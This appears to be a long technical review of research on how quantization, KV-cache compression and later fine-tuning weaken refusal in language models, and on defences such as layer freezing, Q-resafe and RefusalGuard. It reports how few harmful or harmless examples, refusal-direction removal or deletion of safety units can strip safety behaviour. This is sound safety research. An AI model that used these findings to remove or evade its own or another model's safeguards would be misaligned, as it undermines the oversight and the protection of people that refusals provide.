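Suppose the quantization step s is 0.02 and safety fine-tuning adds 0.004 to every weight. A weight that moves from 0.103 to 0.107 rounds to 0.10 both times, so its update disappears. A weight that moves from 0.108 to 0.112 crosses the midpoint at 0.11, so its rounded value goes from 0.10 to 0.12. That change is five times as large as the original update.

If the weights are spread evenly between grid points 0.02 apart, an update of 0.004 moves 0.004 / 0.02 = 20% of them across a midpoint. Those weights change by 0.02 and the rest don't change, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, the same as the original update.

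Rounding adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation of √(0.004 × 0.016) = 0.008, twice the size of the update, but a layer adds up the effects of thousands of weights. If 10,000 updates all push an output in the same direction, they contribute 10,000 × 0.004 = 40, while independent noise contributes only about √10,000 × 0.008 = 0.8.

Rounding preserves the average only if the weights are spread evenly. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DAQ* where they are not. A base weight of 5.0 sits exactly on a grid of whole numbers, fine-tuning moves it to 5.3, and rounding returns it to 5.0. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to answer in a distinctive conversational style, then quantized it to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Fine-tuning raised the style score, which runs from 0 to 2, from 0.215 to 1.709. Quantization cut it to 1.323 or 1.081, depending on how many weights shared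 a scaling factor, so the model lost 26% or 42% of the gain. Its general ability barely changed. Choosing scaling factors to minimise rounding error lowered the style score further, to as little as 0.260, close to the base model's.

This is good evidence that rounding can erase fine-tuning, but the conditions made this more likely. DeepSeek released the base weights in FP8, so many of them may have started on or near grid points. The experiment also measured style, not refusal.

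If rounding generally erased small edits, it should also undo edits that remove refusal. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-4B whose refusal direction had been removed. After quantization to 4 bits, its rate of harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, and it still refused none of the 313 harmful prompts. They suggest that quantization partly erased the edit, but the difference is only about nine prompts.

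### Refusal by bit width and method

The standard approach rounds every weight to its nearest grid point, but Nagel, Amjad and colleagues showed in *Up or Down?* (2020) that choosing whether to round each weight up or down by its effect on the network's task works better. AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, use sample text to choose the stored values. Many people who run models on their own computers instead use GGUF files, which come in a range of precisions, including a popular 4-bit scheme called Q4_K_M.

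*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on harmful requests from AdvBench and several measures of answer quality. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed level or improved. GPTQ cut refusal by 68.2 points in Llama-3.2-1B and 12.3 in Mistral-7B, and AWQ cut it by 61.8 and 15.9 points in the same models. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Larger drops in GGUF builds began at 3 bits, where Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points.

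At 4 bits, the quantization method therefore matters more than the bit width. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal declined more steadily as they reduced the number of bits in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before quantization, the model complied with 0.3% of AdvBench requests. The table shows its harmful compliance after quantization, in percent. The last row gives results for their repair method, discussed below.

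| Method | Trains the model too? | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | No | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| AQLM | Yes | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| LLM-QAT | Yes | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| QLoRA | Yes | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |
| Q-resafe | Yes, to restore safety | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 12.4 |

AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also fine-tune the model on ordinary conversations, so their results mix the effects of rounding and training. With QLoRA, harmful compliance is 41.7% at 8 bits and hardly higher at 4, which suggests that training caused most of the increase at those precisions. AWQ isolates the effect of quantization better. However, the study's highest AWQ figure, 42.4% at 4 bits, comes from a test with altered sampling settings. The original model complied with 25.1% of requests under those settings, so the fair baseline is 25.1%, not the 0.3% measured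 without them.

Other models refuse about as often after quantization, or more often. Prosvirnin and colleagues found that refusal rose slightly at 4 bits in all four ordinary models they tested, including from 75.4% to 78.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 95.8% to 96.2% in Gemma-2-9B. Kaya cites *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) among the studies that found little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusal.

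Kaya found that quantization made one model more likely to comply with harmful requests in one test, and another model less likely in a second test. The first test started the model's answer to each of 562 harmful requests with eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see how easily it could be led past a refusal. Four-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Human labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, but with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts and did not supply the start of the answer. Four-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had become more cautious rather than better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

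The two audits got different results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 22.7 and 20.9 points less often than the original. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ build behaved like the original and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The audits used different prompts and different quantization software. Knowing the model and the quantization method is evidently not enough to predict the effect on refusal.

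### Comparing rounding with random changes of the same size

Perhaps any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would push a given model in the same direction. To find out, Kaya calculated the rounding error for each weight matrix W:

E = Q(W) − W

Adding E to the 16-bit weights reproduced the 4-bit model's behaviour, as expected. Kaya then built models with the error reversed (W − E) and six models with random errors of matched size. Three of the six used the real errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three used Gaussian noise. The table shows the change in compliance from the original model, in percentage points.

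| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Random errors did not consistently make either model more or less compliant, so the direction of each shift depends on the particular pattern of rounding. Larger errors caused larger shifts. With errors half the size of the real rounding errors, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, although the probability it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed. A developer who checked only that probability would probably miss the shift.

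This does not mean that rounding error in general affects models differently from random error. The six random errors shifted Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so some may have had effects that cancelled out in the average. The effects of other real quantizers also varied. Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, while MXFP4, another 4-bit format, left Qwen2.5-3B unchanged in the forced test and cut Llama's compliance with jailbreaks by 16.0 points.

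The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rounding returns a model to its base version, because such a return should have made Llama comply more. Rounding may still have erased safety fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-3B, where reversing the rounding error seemed to strengthen safety, but Kaya did not test whether the error pointed back towards the base model.

A single answer is a poor guide to how quantization affects refusal. Even the 8-bit builds changed the judged outcome on 3% to 10% of the forced-opening prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates stayed about the same. Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit build after correcting for multiple tests, and Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF builds changed by at most 2.6 points. The larger 8-bit losses in *Q-resafe* are inconsistent with both results.

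### Whether particular layers are responsible

Little evidence links these losses to particular layers. Kaya's controls changed all the quantized matrices together, so they cannot show which layers mattered.

Prosvirnin and colleagues compared layers before and after quantization. At the last token of each prompt, they translated every layer's state into the words it could lead the model to produce, and checked whether words about danger or refusal were more common for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. In four of six models, the layers where this separation was strong overlapped by more than 90% between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. This suggests danger recognition mostly stayed in place, but the measure is correlational, and refusal had not fallen in these models. They also mention that restoring the original weights in a few layers, chosen using the refusal direction, noticeably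 changed a 4-bit model's behaviour. A full version of that experiment, on a model that had lost refusal, would settle the question.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) also found that quantization did little to move the refusal direction. The most effective direction came from layer 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after either 8-bit quantization or AWQ. Weight pruning, by contrast, shifted its layer or token position in four of five cases. But a model can refuse much less often even when the direction barely changes. In Kadadekar's quantized builds, the direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, including in builds that lost most of their refusals.

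The strongest layer-by-layer results come from quantizing the KV cache. As a model writes, each layer caches two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token so that attention doesn't have to recompute them. The cache can take up more memory as the text grows, so operators often quantize it and leave the weights alone. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) reduced one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits, numbering the layers from 0, and counted how many of the original refusals became compliance.

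| Model | Layers | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 3 | 34.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 31 | 23.5% |

The sensitive layer is near the input in three models, below the ranges usually published as safety layers. Quantizing any one of 12 layers in Mistral, or of 33 in Yi, removed more than 10% of refusals, so singling out one layer understates how many are vulnerable. Qwen's first layer may also affect everything the model writes. Quantizing its whole cache to 6 bits multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 1,803. Mistral is more worrying because it lost 15.2% of its refusals with the whole cache at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

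These single-layer figures come from a coarse quantizer that uses one grid for an entire layer. With the finer grid that Xu and colleagues used to simulate deployment, Gemma lost only 0.8% of refusals with every layer at 3 bits. The single-layer test therefore locates weak points but overstates how many refusals would be lost in practice.

The sensitive layers look different again when the measure is general performance. *dMX* (2026), which sets precision separately for each part of a model, mostly kept higher precision in the first few and last layers of two Llama models and allowed lower precision in the middle. Aligned models begin to treat harmful prompts differently in their middle layers, so an allocation that protects general ability might protect refusal poorly, but this is only a hypothesis because the allocation was not tested on refusal.

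### Quantizing without losing refusal

Ordinary quantizers are designed to reproduce the original weights or outputs closely, without giving priority to what fine-tuning changed. The method in *DAQ* instead chooses scales that preserve the direction in which each weight changed from the base model. It needs the base model's weights but no sample text. With the same grouping of weights, it raised the style score of FP8 DeepSeek-V3 from 1.081 to as much as 1.718, slightly above the unquantized model's score, but its effect on refusal is untested.

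Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, apply a similar idea to the model's output. They adjust the weights' scaling and rotation before rounding, using the loss

distance from the aligned model − 0.75 × distance from the base model

where each distance compares probabilities over 500 selected tokens. The second term uses the tokens on which the two models differ most. On Llama-3.1-8B, with both weights and internal states at 4 bits, the score on SafetyBench rose from 57.5 with the best comparison method to 60.1, against 62.6 before quantization. Perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. The procedure took 26 minutes on one GPU for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for the comparison method. But SafetyBench scores accuracy on safety questions, not refusal, and on Qwen2-7B the gain was only 0.3 points.

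For the KV cache, Xu and colleagues first check why the sensitive layer fails. A channel is one position in the key or value vector. Suppose one channel's values span a range of 30 and another's span 1. A shared 4-bit grid with 15 intervals has a step of 2, so most or all of the second channel's values round to the same number. Giving that channel its own grid reduces the step to about 0.07. The diagnostic is

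PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate grids / refusals lost with a shared grid)

Finer quantization grids can restore refusal when PCR is high, but when it is low the operator has to keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. Some models need both. The procedure takes about 35 GPU-minutes and recovered up to 97% of lost refusals, usually adding 0% to 7% to memory use and less than 1% to latency.

*Q-resafe* repairs the quantized weights themselves. Chen and colleagues answer each prompt with both the original and the quantized model, then use DPO to train the quantized model to prefer the original's answer. They update a chosen share of the weights, starting with those that have the highest SNIP scores. At 4 bits, the repair took little compute but worked best when most of the weights could change. Harmful compliance fell from 42.2% to 13.9% when the top 20% of weights were updated, which took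 0.5 GPU-hours. Updating the top 60% took 1.2 GPU-hours and lowered it to 1.8%, while updating all of them took 2.1 GPU-hours and lowered it to 1.6%.

A version without training keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4. In one sampling test, its harmful compliance rate was 30.6%, close to the original model's 29.8% and below AWQ's 37.1%. If this version also selected 60% of the weights, the study's default, it would use an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, losing most of the memory saved by quantizing every weight to 4 bits.

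Quantization can even restore refusals that a model lost during fine-tuning. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) train a probe at each layer of the original aligned model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. As they quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, they adjust the quantizer so that the model's states on harmful prompts fall on the harmful side of each probe, while its states on harmless prompts stay close to their original values. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on data with 0% to 20% harmful examples, the average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and general-knowledge accuracy fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. The process takes about 40 minutes on one consumer GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model and needs harmful prompts, but no written refusals.

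## How later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make particular answers more likely. Training on harmful answers removes refusal, and training on ordinary data can too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported both effects in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). According to a summary by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ten harmful examples could be enough to weaken safety, and harmless instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened it. Later studies have measured how little data it takes and what changes inside the model.

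### How much harmless data it takes

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B until it complied with none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, which raised harmful compliance to 66.96%. Using 5,000 examples raised it only to 67.88%. At the study's usual settings, 100 examples amount to 25 weight updates, so almost all of the damage can happen very early.

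The table shows harmful compliance, in percent, for this model and for others with either no extra safety training or supervised training on 256 or about 10,000 safety examples.

| Model and extra safety training | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
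| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 0.0 | 67.0 | 67.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The collapse after 100 examples depends on training all the weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples did far less damage, although the damage grew with more data.

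Training all the weights also damaged the Llama models' general abilities. The version without extra safety training fell from 68.6% to 55.0% on the MMLU knowledge test after 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, when guessing would score about 25%. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that refusal can fail without much loss of general ability. After 100 examples, its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, while its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

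### Which data do the damage

How much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal depends heavily on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of their datasets teach a model to follow general or coding instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two teach a single task (school maths from GSM8K and medical questions from MedQA). They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

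Among the LoRA versions of the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The maths and medical data mostly changed it by no more than a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths training raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by up to 26 points.

Fine-tuning on maths data isn't reliably safe in other models either. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with LoRA and measured harmful compliance of 34% to 39% on three benchmarks. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of data, and its harmful compliance stayed below 2%. The training setup may explain the difference, since Cao and colleagues trained only the attention matrices and used 1,600 examples.

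Within one dataset, some examples weaken refusal more than others. Bach and colleagues ranked examples from the Dolly dataset by the size of the gradient each produced in the aligned model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the 20% with the largest gradients raised harmful compliance from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on the 20% with gradients nearest the median raised it only to 5.8%. The content of the high-gradient examples was mostly unremarkable, but their answers were very short, averaging 11.5 tokens, which did not match the model's wordy style.

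Carefully selecting the fine-tuning examples usually reduces the loss of refusal but doesn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. After fine-tuning on these examples, the Llama models still complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples. In one of the six comparisons, the selected examples led to more harmful compliance than the random ones.

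Fewer examples still are needed to weaken refusal when the data are openly harmful. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten such examples with LoRA and measured harmful compliance of 69% to 75%. Lee and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B still refused after training on ten examples, but they had frozen its lower 18 layers and used different training data. The number of examples alone is a poor measure of how severe a fine-tuning test is.

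### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mainly builds a route from the model's recognition of harm to a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the end of that route, near the output. Their main evidence is a measure of how strongly refusals react to small changes in the weights. For each of 100 harmful prompts they computed g, the gradient of the log-probability of a written refusal with respect to one block of weights. They then averaged over the prompts:

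F = average of g gᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F, here called sharpness (λ), measures how sensitive the model's refusal behaviour is in the most sensitive direction. A small step of length α in that direction changes the behaviour by roughly ½λα².

Safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered it further in the middle layers but multiplied it by 11.2 in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sharpness for correct answers rose by a factor of only 1.2 in that same matrix.

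The rise in sharpness may be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and refuses with probability p. The gradient of log p with respect to the score for refusing is 1 − p, and F uses the square of this gradient. The square is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, a 2,500-fold increase. Sharpness will therefore tend to fall when a model becomes confident about refusing and rise when it loses that confidence, whatever caused the change. This doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers, so the pattern across layers is still somewhat informative.

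In a patching experiment, Guo and colleagues copied the aligned model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position that produces the first token of the answer. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the difference between the scores for refusing and complying words. As in the patching experiments on refusal training, a strong effect at such a late layer is poor evidence of where the damage began.

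Their analysis of the intermediate layers is more useful. They converted the state after each layer into word scores and found that, after fine-tuning, the signal for refusing words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying words now rose earlier and ended higher. The two signals were already competing before the last layer, and the complying signal outweighed the refusing one.

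### Where in the stack the damage appears

Fine-tuning changes internal states for all prompts, so a layer that changes a lot has not necessarily lost anything to do with safety. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, correct for this with a ratio. They compare each layer's states before and after fine-tuning, using CKA, separately for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts:

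ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that the layer's states changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The ratio was computed for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B after LoRA training on 10,000 worked solutions to maths, coding and other reasoning problems. This training roughly doubled compliance with harmful requests, from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

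In the 3B model, CKA at layer 23 was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones. Measured as 1 − CKA, the change was therefore 0.181 on harmful prompts and 0.080 on harmless ones, a ratio of about 2.3. At the last layer, the change on harmful prompts was three times as large, at 0.541, but the change on harmless prompts was 0.528, so the ratio was only 1.02. The layer that changed most was thus among the least specific to harmful prompts. The ratio is unreliable when both changes are tiny, as at layer 6, where it reached 2.2 although the states had hardly changed.

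Asif and Amiri measured how far fine-tuning rotated the directions associated with refusal. For a single direction, their measure is 1 − |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between its old and new positions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 0.21 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 16 and 0.22 at layer 24. The peak is halfway through the model's 32 layers, and they report nothing above layer 24, although they describe the damage as greatest in the "mid-to-late layers".

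| Study | What it measured | Layers with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Sensitivity of refusals to weight changes | Last of 32 |
| Bach and colleagues | Match between gradients and the direction back to the pretrained weights | Last layer, with no effect in the middle third |
| Asif and Amiri | Rotation of the refusal directions | 16 of 32, among five layers from 8 to 24 |
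| Zhu and colleagues | Change on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones | 20–26 of 36 in the 3B model, 15–19 of 28 in the 7B model |
| Cao and colleagues | Separation of harmful from harmless prompts just before the answer | Loss begins 30% to 69% of the way up and is greatest in the last third |

The last three results are consistent with damage that starts around the middle layers and carries forward in the residual stream. The first two concern weights and gradients rather than hidden states, and they are better evidence of how the output responds to training than of where the model's treatment of harmful prompts first changes.

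To test whether their bands mattered, Zhu and colleagues also repeated the reasoning training with a penalty, applied only in the band, on moving the model's internal states along a direction that separates refusing from complying. In the 7B model, this reduced harmful compliance to 11.3%, below its original level. In the 3B model, the rate fell only to 18.7%, because the states kept moving in the layers above the band. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the rate back to 10.0%. A wider band wasn't always better, since adding four layers in the 7B model raised harmful compliance to 19.3%.

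How much fine-tuning weakens refusal depends on the model, even with one kind of data. The same reasoning data did not raise harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, and Gemma's rate of harmful compliance fell from 12.7% to 5.0%.

### Protecting the refusal directions

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, keeps the refusal directions steady while the model learns a new task. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the internal states at chosen layers. Before training, it extracts several refusal directions from the aligned model at each of these layers. The loss is

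task loss + λ × average ‖P(edited state − original state)‖²

where P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. If an edit moves a state by 3 along a refusal direction and by 4 at right angles to it, the penalty counts 3² = 9 and ignores the rest.

After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.9% to 2.0% of harmful requests, compared with 69% to 75% when the training used LoRA. After training on GSM8K, it complied with 3.5% to 5.0%, compared with 34% to 39% with LoRA, and solved 79.3% of the maths problems, compared with 81.0% with LoRA.

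LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard changes states, so this comparison alone cannot show that the penalty is responsible. A better test varies λ and keeps everything else the same. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cut harmful compliance from 41% to 12%, while the score on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%. At 0.5, compliance was 7% and the task score was 74.9%.

This is good evidence that movement along these directions contributes to the loss of refusal. The method helps developers who want to keep refusal, but it does not stop someone who wants to remove refusal, because they can leave out the penalty.

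### Do models drift back to their pretrained state?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues explain this fragility in general terms by treating a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can be used to encode it in fewer bits. They argue that further training changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, and that the smaller the dataset, the larger the change. Safety datasets are much smaller than the pretraining corpus, so the model loses what it learned from them first and moves back towards its pretrained behaviour. They call this elasticity, and found that it was stronger in larger models and in models trained on more pretraining data.

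Bach and colleagues looked for this drift by measuring the KL divergence between models' outputs, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities. After training on high-gradient examples, Llama-3.1-8B was 0.51 from its pretrained version and 0.14 from its aligned version. After training on moderate-gradient examples, the distances were 0.68 and 0.06. The high-gradient examples, which were more damaging, left the model closer to its pretrained version, as the hypothesis predicts, though still much closer to the aligned one. They don't report the distance between the aligned and pretrained models before fine-tuning, so the size of the drift is unknown. A model that stops refusing for any reason will also tend to resemble its pretrained version more.

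Elasticity would be a stronger explanation if later fine-tuning pushed the weights themselves back toward their pretrained values. Bach and colleagues found the direction back by subtracting the aligned weights from the pretrained ones. In each part of the model, they took the 1,000 weights that safety and instruction training had changed most and measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each example's gradient.

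| Model and part | High-gradient examples | Moderate-gradient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention values | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5, last layer, attention output | 0.276 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5, middle layers | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer, MLP | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer, attention values | −0.029 | −0.033 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layers | −0.020 | −0.024 |

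Two random lists of 1,000 numbers usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so some of the last-layer values are too large to be chance. But the values hardly differ between the two groups of examples, although one group did far more damage than the other. There is no effect in the middle layers, where several studies found changes in refusal.

The sign of the cosine is also a problem. Training moves weights against the gradient, so under the paper's definitions a positive cosine means a step away from the pretrained weights. Unless Bach and colleagues reversed a sign without mentioning it, their largest values are evidence against the hypothesis.

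Other results also fit poorly with elasticity, the idea that further training sends a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If any further training does this, it is hard to see why Alpaca weakened refusal in every model that Cao and colleagues tested, while the same amount of maths or medical training usually didn't. According to Bach and colleagues' summary, elasticity also predicts that more thoroughly aligned models revert faster. Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they trained all the weights on 100 examples. Models that had been safety-trained on about 10,000 examples lost less refusal than those safety-trained on 256, for both Llama and Qwen and with both Alpaca and Dolly. This test isn't decisive, because Ji and colleagues' own experiments on this prediction used data that opposed the alignment, not harmless data. Drift towards pretrained behaviour describes some fine-tuned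 models fairly well, but it doesn't yet explain why they lost their refusals.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A fine-tuned model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but answers anyway. Cao and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by training probes on each aligned model and applying them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. Keeping the probes fixed tested whether the original representation survived, since a newly trained probe could have found the same information in a different form.

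They read the model's state at the last token of the request and at the last marker that a chat program adds after the request to begin the model's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at this second position. At each position, they measured the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the scores' spread, and expressed it as a share of the aligned model's value.

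At the end of the request, this share was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last marker, the median was 0.87 in versions that still refused harmful requests and 0.38 in those that did not. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. The separation was smaller in versions whose harmful compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87).

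For example, a request about how to rob a bank scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct just before the model answered, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. After maths training, the request scored 1.01 and the model refused. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery.

Some change at the last marker is normal, because fine-tuning trains the model on answers that start there. Cao and colleagues used a probe for request length as a control. That probe's separation also fell, to 0.72 where refusal survived and 0.58 where refusal weakened, but it tracked refusal much less closely than the harm probe's did.

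These results rule out the possibility that the model simply forgets what is harmful, at least in a way that a probe would detect. They do not show that the model still uses this information. They are also not evidence against the model drifting back to its pretrained state, because Lee and colleagues' probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models.

Models' answers also suggest that they can still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning weakens refusal. Asif and Amiri scored whether answers showed awareness that a request was harmful. After LoRA training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 29.5% of requests on one benchmark but scored 0.89 out of 1 for awareness.

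Zhu and colleagues found a similar split after reasoning training. A probe for harm stayed about 98% accurate, but a probe that predicted from the prompt whether the model would refuse became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The 3B model still refused about 80% of the harmful prompts, so their conclusion that the model no longer acts on what it recognises is too strong as a general description.

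The second probe may have failed because it reads only the prompt, while the models now decide whether to refuse as they write. Reasoning training taught them to write out their thoughts before answering. The 3B model did this for 46% of harmful prompts and the 7B model for 60%. About 40% of the answers with written reasoning were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of those without it. In two-thirds of the harmful cases, the reasoning explicitly mentioned safety or ethics.

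If a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, restoring refusal should take little data. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so part of this recovery could be over-refusal.

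## Freezing or repairing the layers that carry refusal

Fine-tuned models usually still recognise harmful requests, so it might be possible to protect or restore their refusals. A developer can freeze the layers that carry refusal so that later training cannot change them, or let the training run and then repair the damage. Both methods depend on knowing where refusal sits in the model, so trying them is a practical test of whether knowing the layer depth helps make refusal last.

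### The case for freezing

Freezing a layer means leaving its weights out of each training update. The layer still runs, and the rest of the model can still learn the new task. If refusal depends on a known range of layers, freezing those layers should preserve it, whatever the fine-tuning data contain. The method suits companies that fine-tune models for customers, because the companies control which weights can change.

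*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed freezing the middle layers it had located during fine-tuning. According to Lee and colleagues, this largely preserved refusal where fine-tuning all the weights destroyed it. Those tests fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions or on backdoor examples, which train a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, froze smaller parts of the model. They argue that safety training mainly teaches a capable model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, along with a few standard refusals. A choice that simple should depend on few components. To find them, they scored each neuron or channel by how much its value varies across a set of prompts and how large the weights that read it are:

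importance = variance of the value × (size of the weights that read it)²

They computed this score on safety prompts and again on ordinary tasks. The units that mattered mainly for safety made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and most of the others contributed to both safety and ordinary tasks. Removing the safety units raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%.

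Li and Kim then fine-tuned two models on the harmless instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly. In one version they froze the safety units and the most safety-relevant of the shared units, about 7% of the model in total. In another they froze all the safety and shared units. The frozen versions trained for twice as many epochs, so that they fitted the new data at least as well as the unfrozen ones. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance on HEx-PHI (%), as judged by Llama-Guard-3, Meta's safety classifier.

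| Model and data | Before | Nothing frozen | About 7% frozen | All safety and shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 2.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 2.4 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 5.8 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
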